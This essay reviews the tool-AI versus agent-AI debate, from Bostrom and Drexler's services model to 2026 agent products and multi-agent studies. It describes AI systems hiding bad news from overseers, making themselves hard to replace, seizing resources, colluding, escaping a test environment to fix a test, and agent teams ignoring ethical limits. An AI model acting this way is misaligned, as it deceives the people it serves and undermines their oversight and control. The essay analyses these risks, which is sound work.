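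Karnofsky had worked on the idea of tool AI in a 2011 discussion with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, according to *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He sketched the tool as a few lines of code that predict and score the outcome of every possible action, then report the action with the highest score. Tallinn thought the prediction step hid a lot of the difficulty, and he asked whether extending such a tool would be trivial. It does look trivial, since a programmer could turn the tool into an agent by replacing "report" with "carry out". The difference still matters as long as a person reads each plan before anything happens, but anyone who has the tool could make that change.

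Bostrom answered in the tenth chapter of *Superintelligence*, which compares four kinds of AI. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for orders. A tool resembles ordinary software and has no goals.

Bostrom doubted that tools would be enough. A modern economy contains too many kinds of jobs for anyone to write a special program for each, so developers would rely on programs that search for solutions. A powerful search may satisfy the stated criterion in a way that nobody intended. In one experiment he describes, an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator without a capacitor, a part that seemed indispensable. It found a circuit that worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. He also worried that a search for good working methods might find a plan that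 included acquiring more computers or stopping people from interfering. He concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose than to let agent-like behavior emerge by accident.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* points out that an oracle scored on accuracy could raise its score by steering people toward easy questions, or by making the world simpler and so easier to predict. Bostrom thought the categories might overlap anyway, because an oracle might be able to write the source code for a genie, and a genie might predict its owner's commands without waiting to hear them.

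Brian Tomasik, who writes about how to reduce suffering, objected to this way of arguing in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014). He compared it to a proof that two kinds of theoretical computer can solve the same problems, even if one takes vastly longer. He thought Bostrom's conclusions might be true in principle, but that Bostrom hadn't shown such feats would be practical.

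Tomasik expected AI to resemble the economy more than a robot. He first wrote the essay in May 2014, but he probably added this passage between that July, when Hanson published a post it quotes, and November 2015, the date of the update that ends it. He predicted that over the next thirty years people would mostly automate routine processes rather than build individuals with goals. The world would move quickly because many programs together could do amazing things, and AI would be "more of a network property than a localized, discrete actor." His example was bots that make increasingly sophisticated edits to Wikipedia.

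This didn't reassure him about human control. People already struggle to steer economic growth or stop technologies such as nuclear weapons, and he thought AI would make this harder. In the 2015 update, he leaned further toward expecting powerful software tools long before competent autonomous agents, because he thought common-sense autonomous behavior was much harder to build than tools for particular fields.

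Karnofsky and Tomasik did not answer Bostrom's practical objection that if the economy needs millions of different programs, somebody has to write them all. Drexler answers that AI can write them.

### Automating research one task at a time

Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, wrote his report at the Future of Humanity Institute, in the office next to Bostrom's. He circulated it in pieces as Google Docs between December 2016 and November 2018, and the institute published the full report in January 2019.

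Drexler begins with how people actually make AI, which is through research and development. His main argument has three steps:

1. Advances in AI will gradually automate and speed up all human tasks.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. Advances in AI will therefore gradually automate and speed up all of AI research.

Anyone who expects superintelligence already accepts the first step of Drexler's argument, that AI can automate the tasks of AI research, and the rest follows. These tasks include inventing training methods, designing networks and chips, building benchmarks and testing products. They are only loosely connected, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. By 2017, researchers had programs that searched for better network designs and training rules, although people still had to define which options the programs searched.

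In this arrangement, improvements can speed up further improvement without any program changing its own code. Suppose one program designs chips and another designs training methods, and each new version of either makes research 1.2 times as fast. After four new versions, research runs about twice as fast, and after ten, about six times as fast. Good's feedback loop still operates, but across a whole industry.

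Drexler thinks that putting the self-improvement loop inside one system would only make it harder to build. A self-improving agent would have to do everything that the separate research tools do, so combining them doesn't simplify anything. It also hides the work from people who want to inspect it. A company with AI that could design better AI would have good reason to use it in its existing laboratory and little reason to turn it into a self-contained agent.

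Drexler argues that human supervision need not slow such a process so much that a less careful developer gets ahead. He distinguishes participation, guidance and monitoring. People who participate do some of the work, so the machines may have to wait for them. People who guide set objectives and judge results, and people who monitor watch for trouble and step in. Guidance and monitoring can happen alongside the research without delaying every step. He applies this only to basic research, such as finding better algorithms, because products that act in the world need much more human involvement. The division is sensible, but it assumes that basic research stays apart from the world, and an AI that runs experiments on a company's computers is already doing more than abstract work.

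Drexler also separates learning from competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for already knowing what to do. An expert who could no longer form long-term memories would still be an expert. People normally have both abilities, but developers can train an AI system, stop the training and release a fixed version that learns nothing further. If every released system is fixed, nobody has to rely on an AI that rewrites itself while in use.

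Central training has an economic advantage as well. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each drive 30 miles a day collects 3 million miles of experience daily, which would take a single car about 270 years. A manufacturer can train one improved driving system on all of it, test it and send it to every car. Drexler concludes that a machine that learned only from its own experience, as people do, couldn't compete.

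### Bounded services and general ability

A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that a system performs for a client, either a person or another program. Services typically deliver a bounded result with bounded resources in a bounded time. A translation service might draw on superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry to get the wording right, but its task ends when it returns the translated text.

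Limits on an AI's task matter because even a highly intelligent system can have a small goal. Drexler points out that this follows from Bostrom's own view that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. If a system's task ends in two seconds, acquiring property or preventing a shutdown next year would not help it. Bostrom's argument that different goals lead to similar dangerous means therefore applies mainly to open-ended, long-term goals.

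Drexler adds that stronger optimization can make a system safer. A car optimized for racing can't carry forty passengers, and a system optimized to translate with little computation should likewise not spend any of its capacity on plotting. This works only if developers limit the task and penalize resource use and side effects. Otherwise, stronger optimization can make a system less safe, as in Bostrom's examples.

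General ability comes from one service, the development of new services. Suppose a client needs a program that designs dental implants and none exists. One service asks what the client wants, others design and build the program, and others test it and monitor its performance. The collection of services can then design dental implants, which it couldn't do before. Development services can also build other development services, so the process has no obvious limit. Drexler therefore considers the "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) effectively equivalent to the "general" in AGI. His reply to Bostrom's point about the variety of jobs in an economy is that no single program needs to be able to do everything.

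Agents still have a place in this model. A client might order one to drive a car or run a warehouse, and it could be highly intelligent. But it would be one product among many, and AI progress wouldn't depend on it. Drexler is answering two common reasons for thinking that AGI agents are unavoidable, that self-improving AI would turn into one anyway and that agents would be uniquely valuable. He thinks automated research removes the first reason and comprehensive services the second. (Critics soon replied that customers would want agents all the same.)

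Even a large collection of rational AI services need not act like a single rational agent. Some people had inferred that it would from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing a single numerical measure of value, called utility. Elections offer a simple counterexample to this inference. Suppose three services rank plans A, B and C, and the majority decides.

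| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Three AI services can each rank options A, B and C consistently while two of them rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. The group's rankings then form a cycle, so no measure of value can describe its choices. Drexler also notes that a client can consult one service and then its competitor, which is impossible with a single agent.

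This shows that a group of services need not behave as one agent, but a particular group still might, just as a company can coordinate thousands of people who often disagree. Drexler accepts that services might combine into something agent-like by accident, and he thinks researchers should study when this could happen.

### One tunnel, built two ways

Drexler's example is engineering design, which he chose because it seems to need a dangerous kind of AI. A good design system has to understand the world, make plans and talk persuasively to people. A city might, for example, want a railway tunnel built under a river within eight years on a budget of $5 billion.

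The city could give the whole job to one agent. The agent works out what the city wants, designs the tunnel, hires contractors, directs the machines and changes its plans as it learns. In the third year it discovers that the ground is much softer than expected, and the city council might cancel the project if it knew. An agent whose goal is a finished tunnel now has a reason to hide the survey. It also has reasons to save money and make itself hard to replace. Nobody gave it these aims, but they all make a finished tunnel more likely.

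The same project looks different as a set of services.

| Stage | Single agent | Separate services |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Forms its own idea of what the city wants | One service asks questions and drafts a specification |
| Design | Picks the design most likely to succeed | Several services propose, simulate and score designs |
| Criticism | Checks its own work | Independent services look for faults and hidden risks |
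| Decision | Goes ahead | The council chooses among the options |
| Construction | Controls money, contractors and machines | Separate services handle schedules, purchases and machines |
| Improvement | Changes itself as it works | Developers test each upgrade before releasing it |

When the surveying service finds soft ground, it reports this, because its only task is to report on the ground. Planning services then suggest a deeper tunnel, a different route or cancellation. Critics examine each suggestion, and the council decides. No service has the task of finishing the tunnel regardless of the consequences.

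A planning service could still mislead the council if its developers rewarded it for the wrong thing. Drexler proposes to score advice by how well it would turn out *if the client accepted it*. Suppose a plan would be worth $2 billion to the city, and the council has a 50% chance of accepting it after an honest account of the risks and a 90% chance after a misleading one. If the score also depended on the chance of acceptance, the honest account would earn an expected $1 billion and the misleading one $1.8 billion. Under Drexler's rule both score $2 billion, so the service gains nothing by misleading the council.

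| Basis of the score | Honest account | Misleading account |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit to the city | $1 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Benefit if the council accepts | $2 billion | $2 billion |

The usual way of scoring nearly doubles the reward for misleading the council, and Drexler's way removes that advantage. It doesn't reward honesty either, since both accounts get the same score, so the developers would also have to check the service's estimates for accuracy. Drexler grants that bad plans remain possible and that competition for customers could undermine this arrangement, since the most appealing advice may sell better than the best advice.

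Independent critics help only if they don't collude with the planners. Drexler thinks developers can make collusion difficult by using systems with different training and knowledge, having them compete to find one another's mistakes, and giving them no memory of earlier encounters, so they can't return favors.

Competition might also push people to let AI make decisions. Drexler expects this for quick, tactical actions, such as missile defense and high-speed trading. When digging a tunnel, for example, a machine should start the pumps when water comes in. But choosing a new route takes weeks, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer several excellent options for people to choose from. Drexler compares this with American nuclear strategy, which officials revise over years even though it provides for an immediate counterstrike. He therefore expects senior people to keep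 strategic control, partly because they want it.

This is plausible for a city council, which has to answer to voters. It is less convincing for a company that makes thousands of important decisions a week and whose managers almost always approve the first option on the list. Those managers would keep their formal authority while the planning service ran the project. The service that coordinates the others is another weak point. The more the city relies on it to keep the project on schedule, the closer it comes to being the agent the city wanted to avoid. Drexler admits there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents.

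He uses medicine to make the same argument on a larger scale. Nate Soares of MIRI had imagined a superintelligence that, given the goal of curing cancer, steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replies that biomedical research consists of many separate tasks. Some people run experiments or model cells, while others allocate money, review proposals, treat patients or write regulations. AI could help with each of these jobs, and none of them involves the freedom to cure cancer by any available means.

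### What Drexler keeps from Bostrom

Drexler disagrees with Bostrom about the form superintelligence will take, but he accepts that AI will become superintelligent and might do so quickly.

| Premise in Bostrom's argument | Drexler's view |
|---|---|
| AI will speed up AI research, possibly by a great deal | Accepts |
| AI will greatly exceed people at nearly all tasks | Accepts |
| Nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any goal | Accepts, and applies it to small goals |
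| A large lead could bring a decisive strategic advantage | Accepts as a possibility |
| The improvement happens inside one system | Rejects |
| Superintelligence takes the form of a unitary agent | Rejects as unnecessary, but thinks people could build one |
| The first such agent meets a world without comparable AI | Rejects as unlikely |

Drexler therefore disagreed with some people who doubt a fast takeoff. Hanson's thousands of modules resemble Drexler's services, but Hanson thought human-level AI was a long way off. Drexler thought that automated research could reach a pace with "no obvious limits" and that affordable computers might already be powerful enough to run superintelligent software. He estimated that a machine performing a million billion operations a second probably exceeds the working capacity of the human brain. If he was right, the world already had the kind of hardware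 overhang Bostrom described.

The services model also does not guarantee that power will stay divided. Drexler writes that rapid progress with private research tools could leave one organization far ahead of its competitors. Bostrom lists "superpowers" such as hacking and strategic planning, and defines them so that only one agent can have each at a time. Drexler prefers to speak of "supercapabilities", which are enormous by today's standards but which many systems might share. For example, an AI that could hack every computer of 2019 would have no superpower in a world where equally good systems were defending the computers.

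Drexler, like Christiano, expects AI developers to get warnings, in the form of many small, strange failures before they face a large one. Small aircraft crashed before large ones did, and physicists produced low-power chain reactions before they produced explosions. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear pile. The physicists who built the first pile had worked out where the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction lay, but AI developers have no comparable theory, so experience with smaller systems may help them less.

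The premise about the first agent matters most for safety. In Drexler's scenario, people already have superintelligent advice, design tools and security systems when somebody builds a dangerous agent, whereas in Bostrom's they face a superintelligence with only their own intelligence. Drexler imagines services that spend years inventing attacks and defenses, watch for threatening physical activity, and have far greater resources than any likely attacker. If that worked, people could live alongside agents that didn't share their values.

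This is the most ambitious part of the report and also the least developed, and Drexler says openly that his sketch raises more questions than it can explore. Such a system would have to watch the whole world, and whoever controlled it would have much of the power that Bostrom feared an AI might seize. The sketch also requires services to arrive well before agents. Drexler writes repeatedly that they "will (or readily could)" do so, which combines a forecast that anyone can check with advice that developers may not take.

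### The dangers of services

Drexler devotes a chapter to what could go wrong, and other warnings are scattered through the report. He grants that:

- People could use advanced services to build the self-modifying agents that Bostrom described. He expects them to do so unless somebody actively prevents it, because many researchers dream of creating AGI.
- Criminals, governments and other bad actors could use the services to do harm, some of it in ways that nobody has imagined yet.
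- Services that are useful to one person may threaten another's job, business, privacy or military security.
- AI could become very good at pleasing the people it harms. Drexler mentions XiaoIce, a chatbot whose developers trained it to form supportive emotional relationships and to keep conversations going as long as possible.
- Services that are harmless by themselves could interact and start to behave like an agent with bad goals.
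- People may deliberately build adaptive systems with open-ended aims, such as making as much money as possible. He thinks these pose particularly difficult problems.

Drexler also expects ordinary AI risks, including accidents, crime and economic disruption, to arrive sooner than people think, and perhaps in a more acute form, because automated research will speed up AI development. He thinks that under his model, what AI systems might choose to do is a fairly tractable problem, and that how people might choose to use them is a much larger one.

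### Drexler's review in 2023

OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model, a month after Drexler's report appeared. In 2023, Drexler reviewed the report section by section. He thought his abstract model of how people develop and use AI fitted the new situation quite well, even though the technology had gone in a direction he hadn't anticipated at all.

Drexler could point to several successes. Language models had learned a lot about the world without acting in it, which supported his distinction between learning and doing. Developers were using language models to produce training data for other models and judge their answers, so AI was helping to improve AI without any model rewriting itself. Drexler's report had also suggested that AI could learn from books, news and films to predict what people would approve of, and by 2023 such models existed. He remarked that most AI nightmares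 involve felonies, and he thought an AI that consulted one of these models would see that nobody wanted it to turn the world into paperclips.

Drexler's main mistake was about specialization. He had expected separate systems for separate services, and had written that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's route. But a single language model can translate a novel, suggest a route and write a computer program. Drexler replied that general models make specialization easier, because developers can adapt one to a particular job with some extra training or a written instruction. That is true, but it changes the safety argument. His race car was safe to leave in a bus station because it couldn't do a bus's work, whereas a general model told to act as a translator still has its other abilities.

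Drexler conceded part of this. He had argued in 2019 that packing every ability into one agent would be much more complicated than building many services, but in 2023 he wrote that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened that argument. General agents now looked easier to build than he had thought. He also found it "far from reassuring" that models without goals of their own could play characters who had them. A model that plays a would-be world conqueror, and has the means to act, may be as dangerous as a model that actually has that goal.

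Some of Drexler's successes are hard to judge because his model fits so many outcomes. An agent that does whatever its owner asks also provides a service, and the 2019 report explicitly counts general-purpose agents as possible services, so almost any commercial AI would qualify. His claim about specialized components was more specific, and it failed most clearly. His claim that automated research wouldn't need a self-improving agent was also specific, and it had held up, although in 2023 research was nowhere near the fast, fully automated loop he had described.

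Drexler still knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful unitary agent would be safer or more valuable than a well-organized group of systems with separate roles. He blamed the continuing enthusiasm for such agents on inertia, anthropomorphism and bragging rights. But he thought people would probably build them anyway, and he expected the main threat to come from careless, malicious or power-hungry people.

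## Whether AI services would be replaced by agents

Inertia and prestige can't be the whole explanation if agents work better than services, as several of Drexler's critics thought they would. These critics accepted that services might come first, but expected competition to favor agents as soon as developers could build them.

Gwern Branwen had already made this argument in 2016, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which replied to Holden Karnofsky's idea of AI that only gives advice. Branwen argues that customers will prefer an AI that acts, and that an AI that can act will also think better.

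People on both sides often ran three questions together:

- Does an AI have to be an agent to have general ability?
- Will people build agents even if it doesn't?
- Could a collection of services behave like one agent?

Even if Drexler is right that general ability doesn't require an agent, people could still build many agents because they want them.

### The cost of waiting for a person

Branwen's economic argument relies on Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that the steps left unimproved limit how much faster a whole process can become. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading program's decisions, improving the program can at most double the speed of those decisions.

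Suppose someone spends an hour checking each piece of work before it goes out. The incentive to remove that person grows as AI improves.

| Time the AI needs | Total time with the check | Gain in speed from dropping the check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | 10 hours | 1.1 times |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 2 times |
| 6 minutes | 66 minutes | 11 times |
| 36 seconds | about 61 minutes | 101 times |

People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, good players won by picking among moves the program suggested. From around 2007, according to Branwen, teams increasingly won because the opposing person made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking the wrong square. He expects people to lose their skills in other fields too once they rarely have to correct the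 machine.

Branwen adds that advice is usually a substitute for what customers want. Somebody who asks Google Maps for a route, for example, wants to reach the destination, preferably without driving. He accepts that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents in some fields, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

Drexler's distinction between participating and monitoring answers part of this, because a person who watches while the AI works doesn't add an hour to every task. An hour also matters much less in drug development, where a trial takes years, than in trading. Peter McCluskey, whose review of Drexler's report Hanson quotes on Overcoming Bias, looked for a realistic example in which the delay would give people a strong reason to use an agent. He couldn't think of one, but he found the search for a cancer cure "close enough to be unsettling."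 He thought that having people check each step of that search might delay the cure by hours or perhaps months, compared with leaving everything to an agent.

### Choosing what to compute and learn

The technical half of Branwen's argument is more ambitious, because it denies that a tool could be as intelligent as an agent. His reason is that a system learns faster when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an AI has to find that temperature to the nearest degree. It would need something like a thousand tests at random temperatures, but only ten if it chose each temperature to halve the remaining range.

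Branwen finds such choices at every level of AI. A network can choose which parts of its input to examine closely and how long to keep computing. During training, a system can choose which examples to study and how large a correction to make after each mistake. One program can design another, and a system with access to the world can run experiments. AlphaGo began by learning to predict the moves in human games. It became superhuman only by playing its own games, where it could try positions that never appeared in the human ones.

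He also gives a short proof that the best possible agent must be at least as good as the best possible tool, because an agent can always choose to do nothing except give advice. He admits that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof considers only performance. A tool that performed slightly worse but was much cheaper to train, or easier to check, might still sell better.

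A larger difficulty is that Branwen uses "agent" very broadly. By his standard, a translation program that chooses which words to process twice is already a little like an agent, though it lacks the open-ended, long-term goals that Bostrom's takeover argument requires. Drexler can also assign many of the choices Branwen describes to separate services, with one selecting training data and another designing networks, which is how he expects automated research to work. Branwen makes a good case that capable AI has to make decisions, but he doesn't show that a single system has to make them all.

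### What the critics of 2019 granted

Rohin Shah wrote a long summary of Drexler's report in January 2019 and added his own opinion. He agreed that services would come before a single general agent, because systems built from separate parts are available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single general system to outperform a collection of services at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on computer vision and language, where engineers had spent years assembling systems from parts before single networks trained "end to end", from the raw input to the final answer, outperformed them.

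Drexler replied by email that nobody can train a broad set of abilities end to end, because it isn't one task with one answer. He saw little reason for direct links between skills as different as organic synthesis and ancient Greek. Shah suspected that such skills look separate only because human minds are limited. Two years later, he argued more precisely that, for any task, a single system outperforms an assembly of parts once it has enough data, computing power and model size, and that harder tasks require more of each. On this view, people use assemblies for the hardest tasks at any given time. Single systems gradually take over those tasks, while people start using assemblies for still harder ones.

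Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019). He was sympathetic to the forecast that services would replace people at most mentally difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. But he objected that powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, while weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with an agent.

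Ngo used his own post as an example. To write it, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which he had formed from conversations and reading and kept revising as he wrote. He couldn't see how to divide that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. A network might develop useful internal parts by itself, but Drexler's argument requires parts that each do a known job. Without that requirement, Ngo pointed out, each lobe of the human brain would count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the usual ways. He also thought merging services that needed many of the same abilities would be more efficient.

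Ngo thought technical safety researchers should concentrate on agents even if services came first, though he was less confident about this. He expected agents to overtake services eventually and to be much more likely to cause a catastrophe. A large risk is generally easier to reduce by a given amount than a small one. Removing a tenth of a 50% risk lowers the chance of disaster by 5 percentage points, slightly more than removing nine tenths of a 5% risk would.

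Hanson sided with Drexler. In the Overcoming Bias post that compared AI services to firms, he interpreted the critics as claiming that tasks, rather than innovations, are lumpy. He granted that the latest machine-learning systems had less visible structure than the systems they replaced, but he called it a vast exaggeration to conclude that far larger systems would have little internal structure. He thought software beginners typically overestimate how easily they can build something large without structure, and that people who worry about AI were making the same mistake.

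The blogger Scott Alexander was less sure. In his review, Alexander (2019), in *Book Review*, wrote that Drexler's picture now seemed like common sense, and that it worried him not to have thought of it when he read *Superintelligence*. He agreed that AI of the sort that existed in 2019 would have to change a great deal to become Bostrom's agent. But he had three doubts:

- Some problems, such as planning a defense against nuclear attack, have few past examples to learn from and seem to require common sense. Drexler thought a system with broad knowledge could solve them without being an agent, and Alexander wondered whether he was right.
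- Agents might be easier to train than services. If developers trained an AI in simulated worlds, somewhat as evolution trained people, it might acquire drives of its own without anyone intending it.
- Thinking may depend on agency. People constantly choose where to look, what to read and whom to ask, and an AI that couldn't do this might eventually fall behind.

Alexander expected pressure to build agents sooner or later because agents would be more effective, and he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed. He hoped that by then services would be good enough to help contain a hostile agent, but he came to no firm conclusion.

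That hope requires services to arrive well before agents. A reader of Shah's summary asked why there should be any delay. Once one service could make long-term plans and another could carry them out, somebody could build an agent by connecting the two and giving them internet access. Shah answered that the pair would have no long-term goal of its own, since its aim would depend on what somebody asked the planner to do, and that people could read each plan before the other service carried it out. The reader replied that somebody in a hurry would skip that step. Shah agreed that the delay was an important point and that Drexler's arguments for it weren't strong enough to convince everybody.

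### General models become agents

The language models of the early 2020s were good evidence for Drexler's view that general ability doesn't require an agent. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict a fixed collection of text, and the model learned a wide range of skills without choosing its training data or trying anything out. Companies then sold models of this kind as services that answered a question and stopped.

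Later progress fit Branwen's argument better. Developers began to train models by trial and error on difficult problems, and Epoch AI found that progress sped up at about that time. Branwen had written that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn something complex from scratch, but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Developers now divide training in much the same way. Models get most of their knowledge from prediction, then learn by trial and error to use it over many steps. Branwen had also been surprised by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only from text, so the two stages were never entirely separate.

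People have now built agents anyway. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced personal assistants called Dots. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), they run on GPT-6 Astra, a general model that OpenAI already had, and each has its own computer in the cloud. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Dots can send email and make purchases on their own initiative. In December, OpenAI offered them to people with cheaper subscriptions, in competition with Meta's assistant, Muse. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026), which compares the two products, notes that they can use their owners' email, logins and calendars.

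OpenAI thus did roughly what Shah's reader had predicted. It connected a general model to a computer and to people's accounts to make an agent. This required no conceptual breakthrough, so people had the service only briefly before they had the agent. This weakens Drexler's hope that people would spend years using superintelligent services to prepare defenses before they met superintelligent agents. Today's agents aren't superintelligent, but if developers keep making agents this way, the next generations of services and agents will also arrive almost together.

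Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares explain the trend much as Branwen did. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on AI risk, they write that laboratories are making AI more like an agent because users want it and it makes business sense. They also argue that training an AI to be more effective makes it more driven, whatever its engineers intend. One of their examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. The model took surprising steps to finish a task people had given it, which is worrying, but this doesn't show that it had a long-term goal of its own.

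Drexler never ruled out such products, since his report counts agents as possible services. In a later post, which a commenter quotes in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he described the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated". The commenter thought that tools tend to become agents, but didn't count this against safety research on tools. Anyone who can build a well-behaved general AI can probably build a badly behaved agent by the same methods, so the danger exists with or without tools.

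Drexler underestimated how important and how broad agents would be. He expected people to order agents for particular jobs, such as driving a car, but two of the largest technology companies now compete to sell agents for nearly everything a person does on a computer. His safety argument relied on tasks having limited time and resources. An assistant that is always on and starts tasks unasked has much looser limits, even if each task is small.

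### Ten thousand copies of one model

In the same month that Dots appeared, OpenAI published a result that looks more like Drexler's model. It had set teams of agents to work on several famous open problems in mathematics, and one team proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down. That team had about 10,000 agents running at once, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and it had the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

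The agents' task had a definite end, and people directed the work throughout. OpenAI's researchers gave different versions of the problem to different groups of agents. When nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. GPT-6 Astra then spent another 17 hours turning the finished proof into a form a computer could check.

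Even the way the agents improved matched Drexler's recommendation to keep learning separate from doing tasks. OpenAI was still training the model they ran on, and the agents improved when the researchers switched them to a better version partway through, not by rewriting themselves.

However, his narrow components were missing. All the agents ran on one general model, and they seem to have worked alone for long stretches. The 10,000 agents produced about 130 billion tokens (short pieces of text) and sent 2.7 million messages. On average, each agent sent around three messages an hour and produced about 48,000 tokens per message.

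This seems to be typical. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that specialization in today's AI teams is often superficial, because the members are usually one general model with different instructions. The teams often gain from working in parallel rather than from dividing labor. This fits Shah's later forecast well. The hardest problem still needed an assembly of many parts, but each part was a general system that could do work that would once have required an assembly. Hanson was also right that a very large system would need structure, although the structure was more in how the agents were organized than in what each could do.

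There is still an economic case for specialists. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), another Google DeepMind paper, takes up Drexler's AI-services model and argues that the best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists. On this view, general ability may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which can do everything alone. A financial report, for example, might need one agent to find news and company filings, another to extract the figures, a third to analyze them, and a fourth to assign the work and write the summary.

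Such patchworks may well become common in routine office work, where a small saving on each task adds up. But the work that matters most for a takeover, such as AI research, is worth a lot of money, so a company has good reason to use its best general model for every part of it, as OpenAI did for Navier–Stokes.

### When a collection acts like an agent

Drexler had shown that a group of rational services needn't act like a single agent. Ngo gave two reasons why a particular group might do so anyway. One was that competition would remove people from the group. A company no longer needs a chief executive who can't improve on the strategy one AI proposes or on the way another carries it out. The services might then merge into one system with an open-ended goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reported that Drexler agreed this was dangerous and considered it more relevant than other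 threats.

The other was the service that coordinates the rest. It would need a broad understanding of the world to combine services for unfamiliar tasks, and it would have to run for a long time to follow complex plans. It would therefore be much harder to limit than a translator, and if it acquired a goal of its own, it could use all the other services to pursue that goal. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator out of limited services too. They would then disagree again about whether a system divided so finely can compete with agents.

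Researchers have since given this problem more attention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) names three ways in which groups of AI systems can fail (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and lists "emergent agency" among seven factors that raise the risk. Genewein and colleagues think that a group of AI agents, like a corporation, could become an agent itself, with aims that differ from its members'. Developers might design such a group, or it might emerge from a market in AI services. It could be more centralized than any human company, because an AI in charge could communicate directly with every member.

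Tomašev and colleagues add that people might not notice the change at first, since developers usually test one system at a time and no single member would look dangerous. The change could also be sudden if somebody introduced a much better program for assigning tasks, which would make the group more capable without improving any of its models. They suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. All this is still a forecast, and the two Google DeepMind papers share an author and some wording, so they aren't independent support.

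Experiments have tested the more modest question of whether a group of well-behaved agents behaves well. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams. In ten of the twelve tasks, a simulated consulting firm advised a client, with managers, specialists and interns exchanging emails. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which American agencies had punished companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, a goal that the lender Countrywide had pursued through discrimination. In the other two tasks, a team of programmers built a news recommendation system and a system for deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

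On average, the teams served the client better but acted less ethically. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams on an ethics scale from 1 to 7. Part of this gap arose because single agents refused more often, but they still led by 2.27 points when the researchers left out refusals. Agents that worked on one part of a problem tended to overlook limits that applied to the whole. When an agent refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Simple forms of review didn't close the gap.

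This counts against Drexler's expectation that safety would come from dividing work into limited tasks and having other systems criticize the results. But the experiment only partly tests his proposal. Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which profit conflicts with ethics, and they don't claim that every model shows the gap. Their agents were also copies of one model working toward a common goal, whereas Drexler wanted critics with different training that compete to find one another's mistakes.

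Keeping agents apart has also proved difficult outside the laboratory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in which OpenAI agents that were meant to work separately acted together for several days against another company. Drexler's safeguards against collusion require systems that differ from one another and don't remember earlier encounters. A company gives up much of that protection when it runs thousands of copies of its best model and lets them exchange messages to solve problems faster.

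## Published reassessments of the classic risk arguments

Christiano, Hanson and Drexler each disputed one premise of Bostrom's argument and left most of the others unchallenged. Readers still had to work out how much of his conclusion would hold if the disputed premise were false. Several people tried between 2018 and 2020. Tom Adamczewski and Ben Garfinkel went furthest, and both worked on the question at the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed.

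By then there were several arguments to assess instead of one. In January 2019 Richard Ngo listed six reasons that people gave for thinking AI safety important. One was roughly Bostrom's argument that a system which single-mindedly maximizes a goal is dangerous. Others concerned misuse by people, or how large AI's effects would be. A good objection to one reason may not apply to the others, so someone can feel they have answered an objection when they have only switched to a different reason.

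### Three steps that use the jump

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) writes that Bostrom's *Superintelligence* treats the alignment problem as the main source of danger. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence will probably arrive through a sudden jump in one system's abilities, and he concludes that an existential catastrophe is likely, meaning one that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future. Misalignment alone doesn't lead to that conclusion, because people or other AI systems could stop a misaligned system that was only slightly ahead of them. Adamczewski argues that Bostrom needs the jump to explain why they couldn't, and that Bostrom uses it in three places: the decisive strategic advantage, the failure of trial and error, and the treacherous turn.

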